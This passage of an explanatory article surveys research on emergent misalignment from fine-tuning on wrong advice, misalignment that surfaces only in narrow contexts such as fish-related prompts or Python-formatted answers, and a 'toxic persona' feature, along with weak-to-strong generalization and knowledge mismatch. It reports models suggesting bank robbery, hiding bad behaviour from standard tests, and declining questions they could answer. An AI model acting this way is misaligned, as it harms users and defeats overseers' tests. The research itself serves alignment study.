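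The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 questions, mostly unrelated to its training subject. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A model trained on wrong car maintenance advice, when asked for ten ways to make money quickly, began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

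All of the wrong-advice sets made GPT-4o misaligned, and none of the correct ones did. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. The grading may partly explain this, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the researchers classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

To find out how much bad data causes misalignment, Wang and colleagues varied its share in a training set fixed at 6,000 examples. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong. With insecure code, it appeared at 75% and was mild even then. The researchers warn that these figures aren't lower limits, because other work has shown that much smaller amounts of malicious data can change a model's behaviour.

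Ouyang, T and Jin found higher thresholds. Their finance models gave no harmful answers to general questions when half or less of the training data was wrong. When 90% of it was wrong, 22.5% of answers were harmful if the errors were obvious and 38.9% if they were subtle. Their coding models gave no harmful answers at any proportion of wrong data. But because they tested at a temperature of zero, they could easily have missed bad behaviour that appears in one answer out of twenty.

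### Bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss

Adding good data can make a model look safe without removing the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the model to write its answers as text strings in the programming language Python. With 20% insecure code in the training data, 22% of these answers were misaligned, and the effect was still present with only 5% insecure code.

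They also trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Because its bad behavior depended on the context, a developer who never mentioned fish would not have noticed it.

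This could matter because trainers' mistakes often come in clusters. If most of the bad answers in a dataset concern one medical speciality, or share a format that one team of trainers uses, a general test might miss their effects.

### A character who gives bad advice

Wang and colleagues examined the model's internal numbers to find out why training on wrong advice about cars would lead it to suggest bank robbery. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that broke these numbers down into 2.1 million features, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice, then tested whether strengthening or weakening each one changed the model's behaviour.

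One feature stood out, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature because, in pretraining text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models in the researchers' main comparison. Several other important features were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

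The researchers suggest that the base model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including some unpleasant ones. If every demonstration contains bad advice, SFT can reduce the loss on all of them at once by making the model act more like a character who would give such advice. That character might also recommend robbing a bank. On this account, the car advice makes the model more likely to use something it had already learned, rather than teaching it to be malicious. The experiments that strengthened and weakened the feature are good evidence that it affects behaviour, though they don't rule out other contributing mechanisms.

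The toxic persona feature was noticeably more active even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code or wrong health advice, although at that level the models gave no misaligned answers in the researchers' test. The feature might therefore serve as an early warning. The result also fits the finding by Dubiński and colleagues that a model can pass a standard test and still have a problem.

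### Bad examples are not equally harmful

The percentage of wrong answers is only a rough guide to how much damage they do. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used 5,900 of Wang and colleagues' wrong answers about careers to train OLMo 3 7B, an open model. About 45% of its answers to the test questions were then misaligned. The researchers estimated how much each training example had contributed, using a quantity called its influence:

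$$-\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell_m$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\ell_m$ is the loss on example $m$, and $\phi$ measures the behaviour of interest, in this case misaligned answers. The gradients $\nabla_\theta$ give the direction in which each quantity rises fastest, and $H$ describes how the total loss curves around the trained weights. An example has a large positive influence if learning it moves the weights in a direction that produces more misaligned answers. The exact calculation takes far too much computation for a language model, so the researchers used approximations and checked them by retraining.

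Removing a random 20% of the bad answers made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. So deleting bad advice could make the model worse, apparently because the remaining advice was more harmful on average.

The contrast was larger when the researchers trained on only 5% of the data, or about 300 examples. One selection produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, higher than the full dataset did, while another produced only about 20%. Even the less influential examples increased misalignment, since the original model rarely gave a misaligned answer.

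The most damaging examples are hard to pick out by reading them. WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text, rated all the bad answers as unsafe, but removing those it rated most harmful did not significantly reduce misalignment. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer who finds the most damaging answers for one model can't assume they are the most damaging for another.

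### Correcting bad answers instead of deleting them

When an audit finds a bad demonstration, the obvious response is to delete it. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared this with replacing the answer. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and the same number of ordinary chat examples. Then he repeated the training after deleting some of the bad answers, or after having another language model replace the same ones with correct advice of similar length and tone. The number of training steps was the same each time. These are the percentages of misaligned answers to general questions, averaged over three runs:

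| Share of bad answers treated | After deleting them | After correcting them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers cut misalignment by about a third. Deleting the same quarter lowered it by only 1.7 percentage points, which could be chance with three runs. The difference between correcting and deleting 10% of the bad answers was also too small to rule out chance. Correction again did better than deletion with a second model, Gemma-4-12B, and with bad financial advice.

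The smaller share of bad data left by correction explains only part of why it works better than deletion. Deleting half of the bad answers leaves 3,424 of them among 10,273 examples, or 33%. Correcting a quarter leaves 5,137 among 13,698, or 37.5%, yet the model trained on the corrected dataset was much less misaligned than the one trained after deletion.

The improvement seems to come from the corrected content. When Epifano had 10% of the bad answers reworded without correcting them, misalignment did not fall. When he deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the misalignment rate was 23.1%, between the rates for deletion alone and for correction. Adding new correct answers helped, but correcting the original ones seemed to help more. The advantage of correction was clear in the first three runs but not in the next three.

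The idea of a bad character may explain this. If all of the medical answers are bad and all of the ordinary chat is good, the model can reduce its loss by learning to act badly only when the subject is medicine. Deleting some of the medical answers leaves this pattern intact, but including correct ones breaks it, because the bad character would be unlikely to give them.

Correction also improved the advice itself. Correcting a quarter of the bad answers raised the scores of answers to new medical questions by 17.3 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting them raised the scores by only 4.5 points. But correcting a demonstration requires a person or program that can supply the right answer, while deleting it only requires recognizing that the old one is bad.

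Developers can also try to repair a model that has already been trained on wrong answers. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it for 35 more steps on secure code reduced its misaligned answers from about 15% to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. For models trained on bad medical advice, Epifano found that a short period of training on corrections left misalignment 12.5 percentage points lower than the same amount of training on general chat did. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat could still misbehave when the prompt resembled the coding examples.

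### Do honest mistakes have the same effect?

The bad advice in these experiments was deliberate. Wang and colleagues asked a language model for wrong answers, and in their most harmful datasets every answer was wrong. Trainers normally try to be right and usually succeed, so their mistakes are mixed with correct answers on the same subjects. Those mistakes are also usually ones a well-meaning person could make, and a model could fit them by imitating someone competent but fallible.

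Some evidence suggests that the apparent intentions behind wrong answers matter. In their original experiments, Betley and colleagues found that insecure code did not cause emergent misalignment when the users in the training examples requested it for educational purposes. The code was just as insecure, but the users had an innocent reason for wanting it. Dubiński and colleagues later found that this protection is incomplete, because GPT-4.1 trained on the same examples did show misalignment when the test questions resembled the training prompts.

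The most direct evidence comes from an appendix by Wang and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on errors that people had made naturally. One dataset had 5,039 poor answers to maths questions, and another had 6,000 insecure functions from public software projects. For comparison, they also trained it on good maths answers and secure functions.

Some of the models gave many misaligned answers, but these models were also incoherent, and good human data had nearly the same effect as bad. Once the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset. The toxic persona feature was also not very active. The researchers concluded that this was probably not emergent misalignment. The misaligned answers were also milder. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, one model suggested asking politely, then putting up a sign, then urinating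 on the lawn every morning to assert dominance.

The incoherence seems to have come from the style of the human text. GPT-4o made minimal, often almost invisible changes to the wording of four datasets, and models trained on the reworded versions were more coherent and less misaligned. This resembles the finding by Chandra and colleagues that models learn more easily from text similar to their own.

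Training a model on maths answers that GPT-4o had written wrong on purpose caused emergent misalignment, but training on people's natural maths mistakes did not. The subject alone can't explain this difference. The intention behind the errors could, but the two datasets also differ in style, difficulty and the number of errors per answer.

This evidence is reassuring but limited. The incoherence appeared within five to ten training steps, so the models that were coherent enough to count may have learned very little from the human errors. None of the datasets consisted of sincere but mistaken advice about health, law or money. In those fields, following a wrong answer can hurt someone, and a subtle deliberate error may look just like an honest one. Wang and colleagues say they can't rule out emergent misalignment from human data. They also found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training,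 which already gave some harmful answers, could give up to three times as many after training on harmless human data.

Mistakes that trainers paste from a chatbot come from attempts to answer correctly, but their style is much closer to that of the deliberate errors that caused emergent misalignment. The failed maths solutions that Chandra and colleagues collected are mistakes of this kind. Training on them improved the models' maths, but the researchers measured only accuracy, not whether the models behaved differently on other subjects.

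## When a model learns more than its supervisor knows

A model trained on flawed answers can become more accurate than the person or model that wrote them. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*. However, the main experiments use small language models in place of human trainers.

### Why a wrong answer can act as noise

Suppose a trainer answers 100 questions about state capitals, 90 correctly and 10 with wrong guesses. The base model has learned all 100 capitals, but it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. A single change, learning to reply with the capital, makes all 90 correct demonstrations more probable. To reproduce the wrong guesses, the model would have to learn ten separate exceptions, each contradicting what it learned from many documents in pretraining.

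The training steps for the 90 correct answers mostly push the weights in the same direction, so they add up, while the steps for the guesses push in various directions. If training is short, the model may learn to name the capital without learning the guesses, and so get all 100 questions right. Each question has only one answer, so this isn't a majority vote.

A model is more likely to copy its trainer's mistakes if they follow a rule. Suppose a trainer, when asked for a state's capital, always names its biggest city, which is sometimes correct. The base model already knows which cities are biggest, so it can match every demonstration, including the wrong ones, just by learning to name the biggest city. Whether a model surpasses its trainer therefore depends on both what it already knows and how easily it can reproduce the trainer's mistakes.

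### Small models in place of people

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues wanted to know whether people could train models far more capable than themselves. To study this with existing models, they used a small model as the supervisor and a large one as the student.

They fine-tuned the supervisor on correct answers, then had it answer new questions, some of which it got wrong. They fine-tuned the student, a much larger base model, on the supervisor's answers. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with ideal training. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

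$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the model trained on correct answers 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and that model, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 75%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero. A high PGR doesn't always mean a large gain. If the three scores were 78%, 79.5% and 80%, the PGR would also be 75%, but the student would have gained only 1.5 points.

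Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 sets of language questions, converted to a yes-no format, and on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move. They also tested them on predicting which of two answers people preferred, using OpenAI's data for training ChatGPT's reward model.

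| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a series of models, each supervising the next larger one |
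| Predicting people's preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

Students outscored their supervisors in nearly every combination of model sizes. But the results were worst for predicting preferences, the only one of the three tasks that is also a step in training chatbots. Even with the extra training on the answers' text, and with training stopped at the ideal moment, the PGR on this task reached only 30–40%. The researchers concluded that today's methods of learning from human feedback will probably work poorly for models that surpass people.

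The good results on language questions may be partly because the largest models' existing knowledge was easy to draw out. On many of these tasks, giving these models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them on correct answers.

### What the student copies

The students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they repeated some of the errors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had gone through the training data once. It apparently learned the task first and the supervisor's particular errors later. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR on language questions by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers.

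Larger student models copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did, even though they have more capacity to learn those errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty reproducing the errors of other, smaller models, at least when the training data is limited.

To reduce copying further, the researchers changed what the student learns from. For a yes-no question, let $w$ be the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", and let $v$ be 1 if the student itself leans towards "yes" and 0 if it leans towards "no". Instead of $w$, the student learns to match

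$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,v$$

For the largest students, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from the supervisor and later relies more on its own answers. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% but the student leans towards "yes", the final target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 80%.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Weak to strong generalization*, GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. With smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also needs a short list of possible answers and an estimate of how common each one is, so it doesn't carry over directly to the free text that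 trainers write.

Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels can also make the right answers easier to find inside a model, even where the model still gives the supervisor's answer. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple program to read the right answer from the large model's internal numbers. The program was right 72% of the time with the base model and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy.

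### Which errors a student inherits

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove how much a student gains in a simplified setting. Each answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. Write $t$ for the true answers, $w$ for the supervisor's and $s$ for the student's. Then

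$$\|s - t\|^2 \le \|w - t\|^2 - \|s - w\|^2$$

The last term is the *misfit*, the error that remains when the student fits the supervisor's answers as closely as it can. By the theorem, the student's true error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

The proof represents each complete set of answers as a point, with the squared error between two sets as the squared distance between their points. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest to the supervisor. The theorem assumes that the student can reach the truth, and that it can reach every point on a straight line between two reachable points.

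The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle, and the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly towards the truth, but it is already as close as it can get. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If the supervisor is 5 units from the truth and the student is 4 units from the supervisor, the student is at most 3 units from the truth, because 5² − 4² = 3².

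The assumption about straight lines holds if developers adjust only the model's last layer, but generally not if they adjust all its weights. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, with the same kind of loss that SFT uses. It also partly relaxes the straight-line assumption, but doing so adds an error term.

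In Charikar and colleagues' simulations, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. They also trained students on the answers of eight small models that predicted a property of molecules, and picked the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was smallest. This student had the lowest true error. However, its error was 1.07, and the simple theorem would allow at most 0.90, so the theorem's assumptions didn't hold exactly.

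Disagreeing with the supervisor doesn't always make a student more accurate. When the researchers swapped the models, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit between them measured how much accuracy the student lost. The larger model isn't always the better one, either. With little pretraining data, the smaller network learned more useful patterns than the larger one, which lost accuracy as its student.

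### Why the more accurate supervisor can be the worse teacher

Real students can't always represent the truth exactly, so they would make some errors even with perfect labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, include these errors and divide the supervisor's into two parts. The student inherits the part that it can represent and filters out the rest. In the simplest version of their model,

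$$\text{student's error} = \text{error with perfect labels} + \text{inherited error}$$

They give two cases in which the supervisors are equally accurate:

| | Student filters out the larger part | Student inherits the larger part |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
| Part filtered out | 4 | 1 |
| Part inherited | 1 | 4 |
| Student's error with perfect labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student's actual error | 3 | 6 |

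The student is more accurate than its supervisor in the first case and less accurate in the second. By the same formula, a supervisor with an error of only 3 would produce a student with an error of 5 if the student inherited all of the supervisor's error. The supervisor in the first column has an error of 5 but is a better teacher, because it doesn't pass on most of its mistakes.

This roughly matches the example of state capitals. A trainer who guesses makes mistakes that are hard for the model to learn, while one who always names the biggest city makes mistakes that are easy to learn. A developer who hires only the trainer with the higher score could therefore end up with the worse chatbot.

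Li and Cai prove that developers can't generally identify the better teacher by comparing supervisors' answers with each other and with their students' answers. In one example, the supervisors and students give exactly the same answers under two different versions of the truth. Under one version, the first supervisor has an error of 3.25 and its student 4.25, so the student is less accurate than its supervisor. Under the other, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. A developer needs correct answers to some of the questions to determine which version is true. Methods such as Dawid-Skene, which infer reliability from agreement, estimate supervisors' accuracy, but not which of their errors a student will inherit.

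Li and Cai call these correct answers "anchors". In their analysis, the number of anchors needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how much their students differ. It doesn't depend on the size of the student, so a large model wouldn't necessarily need more anchors than a small one.

These results apply to simple students that learn by linear formulas, and the experiments use artificial data. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai leave open how often a more accurate supervisor is less valuable to the student in practice.

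*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method in which the student learns, as it trains, how much weight to give each of several supervisors. It typically gave most weight to the most accurate one, without any information about their accuracy. If Li and Cai are right, however, the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from.

### When supervisor and student make different mistakes

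Experiments with language models also suggest that accuracy isn't all that matters. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained every pair on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured how much more often the two models in each pair gave the same answers than one would expect from their accuracy.

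Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy, since a student has more to gain from a supervisor that is much more accurate. After the researchers accounted for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35. They note that this doesn't prove that dissimilarity causes the gain.

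The students began with an average accuracy of 75.1%, 4.1 percentage points below the supervisors, which had already learned the tasks from correct answers. Training on the supervisors' answers raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points, and training on correct answers raised it by 11.2 points, so the PGR was about 46%. Because the supervisors were smaller than the students but initially better at the tasks, the students may have learned something new from them as well as using what they already knew.

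To separate these explanations, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the large model could answer after training on correct labels. The students got 71.9% of these right, which must have come from their own knowledge. They also got 42.2% right on questions where the supervisor was right and the large model was wrong even after training on correct labels, which the researchers attribute to knowledge that the supervisor passed on. Some of these correct answers may be luck, because Burns and colleagues had converted the tasks to yes-no questions, and two training runs of the same model rarely make identical mistakes.

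If students learn from supervisors with different strengths, combining the two models' knowledge could improve a student more than training on correct labels. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student that combined its own knowledge with everything its supervisor knew would gain 14.1 points instead of 11.2. But they also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which would leave less to gain from training one on another's answers.

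### Learning which labels to trust

Developers can also try to remove the supervisor's mistakes before training the student. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70–80% were.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead trained a small network to read the supervisor's internal numbers after it finished an answer and estimate whether the answer was right. The network learned from questions with known answers, then scored the supervisor's answers to new questions. The student trained on the answers with the highest scores. For comparison, other copies of the student trained on the same number of unfiltered answers or correct ones. These are the results for some of the larger students:

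| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Unfiltered answers | Trusted answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

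Filtering helped in all four cases, and in general knowledge and maths it came close to training on correct answers. But the maths students learned by RL, so that row isn't a test of copying. In chess, one student did better with trusted answers than with correct ones, while the other was still 13 points behind.

The table also shows that PGR can mislead when a student starts far ahead of its supervisor. By that measure, the general-knowledge student would have recovered 78% of the gap before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student's score, so their "recovery" figures aren't comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.

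A weak model's answers could be better for training than correct ones partly because the filter changed which puzzles the student saw. About 95% of the selected moves matched the official solution. Replacing the rest with the official moves lowered the Qwen3-14B student's score only slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%, so although some of the supposedly wrong moves were apparently good, they account for little of the advantage. The filter also favoured easier puzzles, but that can't be the whole explanation, because equally easy puzzles with unfiltered answers gave only 35.9%.

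Uzunoğlu and colleagues then used each trained student as the supervisor of a larger one. At the end of this chain, Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the chess puzzles, compared with 6.9% for the first supervisor.

The filter needs some correct answers to learn from, though they can come from a different set of questions. It worked much less well when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also uses the supervisor's internal numbers, and a human trainer has no equivalent. The researchers leave mistakes in human labels to future work. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) focuses on the student instead, arguing that developers should check whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly before they use the supervisor's answer.

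### Students no larger than their teachers

In most of these experiments the student is larger than its supervisor, but *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that it doesn't have to be. In the paper's first setting, the supervisor and student use the same linear formula with $p$ adjustable numbers. The supervisor learns from noisy data, and the student then learns only from the supervisor's answers to $m$ new questions. Both train until they fit their data exactly.

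If $p$ is 1,000 and the student is trained on at least 1,000 answers, the answers determine all of its numbers and it becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With 600 answers, many settings fit equally well, and the training method picks the one with the smallest numbers. The student then keeps only part of what the teacher learned. It tends to keep patterns that vary strongly from question to question and to lose fainter ones. If enough of the teacher's error lies in the faint patterns, the student loses more error than knowledge and outperforms the teacher.

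With too few answers, the student may also lose too much knowledge. The best number depends on how noisy the teacher's data was and how quickly the patterns weaken. If the patterns are all equally strong, the student never gains. When the researchers gave the student more capacity than the teacher, either too few answers or too little capacity could limit what it copied.

These results concern simple formulas, but Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar finding by Busbridge and colleagues, who studied language models trained on other models' output. The student's advantage over its teacher disappeared once it had trained on enough of the teacher's examples, even when the student was much larger.

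### How this fits with the ceiling proof

The ceiling proof assumes that the model fits unlimited demonstrations perfectly and is sampled in the ordinary way, and a student can surpass its supervisor only when one of these conditions doesn't hold. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's first setting, the student stops outperforming the teacher once it has enough answers to copy the teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues likewise expect a PGR of zero with unlimited data and ordinary training. Charikar and colleagues' theorem allows unlimited data, but its student can't represent all of the supervisor's errors, so the fit is never perfect. Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers changes the training objective, so the proof no longer applies.

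In these cases the student does better than its supervisor because it copies imperfectly. More demonstrations or longer training can therefore make the student worse if they only make it match the supervisor's mistakes more closely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses theoretical bounds to reach a similar conclusion, that the supervisor still has to be reasonably good and the student should not be trained too much on the supervisor's labels.

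A student also can't produce knowledge that neither it nor its supervisor has. *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* proves that the effect is possible by treating it as a way to bring out knowledge from pretraining. If the base model never learned the seat of an obscure county, training it on a wrong answer won't teach it the right one.

### Are people like small models?

Burns and colleagues say their experiments may be too optimistic about human trainers, partly because a language model may find people's mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's. Pretraining largely teaches a model to predict what people write, including their misconceptions, but doesn't specifically teach it to predict GPT-2's errors. So although larger students copied small models' errors less, they might copy people's errors more. In early TruthfulQA results, the larger models of 2021 repeated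 popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones did.

To test how much this could matter, the researchers made the supervisor easy to imitate. They added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's verdict, correct or incorrect, and asked for the student's own answer. The student could match the supervisor perfectly by repeating the verdict. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the method that rewards confidence.

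This is an extreme case, since a real model has to infer what a trainer would say. A less artificial experiment on science questions compared supervisors that were equally accurate but made different kinds of mistakes. When the student could easily reproduce the supervisor's reasoning, the student improved very little. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its supervisor. With a mixture of the two, it filtered out the random mistakes and kept the others.

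Human trainers probably resemble the mixture. The model should mostly avoid reproducing their slips and scattered guesses, but it could reproduce a misconception that it has read thousands of times. Its own knowledge may therefore help less with shared mistakes, where voting already fails, than the experiments with small models suggest.

The other concern is that the pretraining data for GPT-4, the student, probably included questions much like those in the language tasks, along with people's correct answers. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to bring out.

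Burns and colleagues answer this with an experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier, which was right 56.6% of the time. The students were DINO models, which learn from images without labels, so they had never seen the category names. The researchers trained only a simple final layer on AlexNet's labels. The better student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it learned from correct labels, a PGR of 42%. A student can evidently surpass its supervisor without having seen correct answers in pretraining. But people are good at sorting photographs into familiar categories, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge beyond what people have.

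The answers in most of these experiments are also short (yes or no, a multiple-choice option or a single chess move), while a trainer's demonstration may run to several paragraphs. A longer answer gives the model more to imitate, including the trainer's style and the steps of a mistaken argument. Burns and colleagues list complicated written tasks among the things still to test. They also suggest replacing the small model with people who know less than the student model, such as third graders, which none of the experiments described here did.

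## What happens when trainer and model know different things

A correct demonstration can still make a chatbot less reliable if there is a *knowledge mismatch*, meaning that the trainer knows more or less than the model. The model may learn to state things it has no basis for if the trainer knows more, and to hold back what it knows if the trainer knows less.

John Schulman, one of the OpenAI researchers behind ChatGPT, made this argument in a 2023 talk, and Goldberg wrote an essay largely to explain it. OpenAI (2022) had already listed the problem among ChatGPT's limitations at launch, explaining that SFT can mislead a model because "the ideal answer depends on what the model knows" rather than on what the trainer knows.

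### Why the loss favours a confident guess

A trainer might write the correct seats of many obscure counties when the base model can only narrow each one down to ten equally plausible towns. If the model gives each town a probability of 10%, the trainer's answer adds $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss. If the model instead puts 90% of its probability on "I don't know" and divides the rest equally among the ten towns, the trainer's answer adds 4.6. The loss doubles because the trainer never wrote "I don't know". Training therefore pushes the model to name a town every time, although it will be right only about one time in ten on counties it hasn't seen.

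The general form is similar. Let $h$ stand for whatever the trainer knows and the model doesn't, and let $q(y \mid x, h)$ be the probability that a trainer with that knowledge gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A model that sees only $x$ minimises its loss with

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then answering as if one had looked it up. The trainers who checked the weather by looking out of the window produced the same effect. The model imitates their certainty as well as their vocabulary, so a user can't tell its guesses from facts it has learned.

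The opposite mismatch occurs when the base model has learned more than the trainer knows. For example, a trainer who knows 60 of 100 county seats writes 60 answers and 40 admissions of ignorance, but the model has learned all 100. The loss is lowest if the model also declines to answer 40% of the time. If it can predict which counties trainers find hard, it will decline on exactly those; otherwise it will decline more or less at random. Either way, it declines questions it could have answered correctly.

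The same problem affects a chatbot's actions as well as its writing. Trainers who demonstrate how to use a search engine will search when they are unsure. A model that copies them will look up facts it has already learned and skip searches it needs. One trainer can know more than the model about one subject and less about another. A doctor, for example, may write about medicine in more detail than the model can support and say less about law than the model could.

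Trainers can't see what a model doesn't know, so they can't write "I don't know" for only the questions it can't answer. Goldberg says developers can easily teach a model to decline a whole type of question, such as anything about people, but that this is a very weak substitute for declining when it lacks the answer. Goldberg proposes reinforcement learning, because it has the model write its own answers and penalizes it for making things up.

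### Two objections from 2023

Readers of Goldberg's essay soon objected that OpenAI's results seemed to contradict it. According to OpenAI, GPT-3 made up facts in 41% of the answers that trainers checked, compared with 8% for the model trained with SFT alone and 17% for the finished InstructGPT, which was also trained with RL. SFT appeared to reduce hallucination, and RL appeared to bring some of it back.

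These figures cover only tasks with a supplied text, such as summarising an article. Goldberg expects SFT to work well on such tasks, because a model can avoid inventing facts by sticking to the text, whatever it learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues also pooled results from models of three sizes. Another reader, who checked the breakdown by size in the paper's appendix, reported that the SFT model beat InstructGPT only at the largest size.

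TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, is closer to the point because its questions come without a text to consult. Here are the results for the largest models when Ouyang and colleagues asked the questions without any special instruction:

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| SFT only | 52% | 27% |
| InstructGPT | 71% | 69% |

SFT nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, but almost all of the gain came from answers that gave no information. InstructGPT did much better on both measures. These results are consistent with the argument about knowledge mismatch but don't confirm it, because a false belief about mirrors is a different problem from an obscure fact that the model never learned.

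The other objection was that fine-tuning can add knowledge. One reader took Schulman to be discussing small-scale fine-tuning, which changes only how a model uses its stored facts, not the facts themselves. But developers often adjust all the weights, and then SFT works like continued pretraining. A model trained on the seat of an obscure county might then learn that fact without picking up a bad habit.

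### Four degrees of knowing a fact

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the first controlled test. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and short questions made from an online database of facts. To find out what the model knew before fine-tuning, they put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they took one answer at a temperature of zero and 16 at a temperature of 0.5, or 170 answers per question in total. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

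| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right at temperature zero | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right at temperature zero | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Right only in some of the more random answers | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
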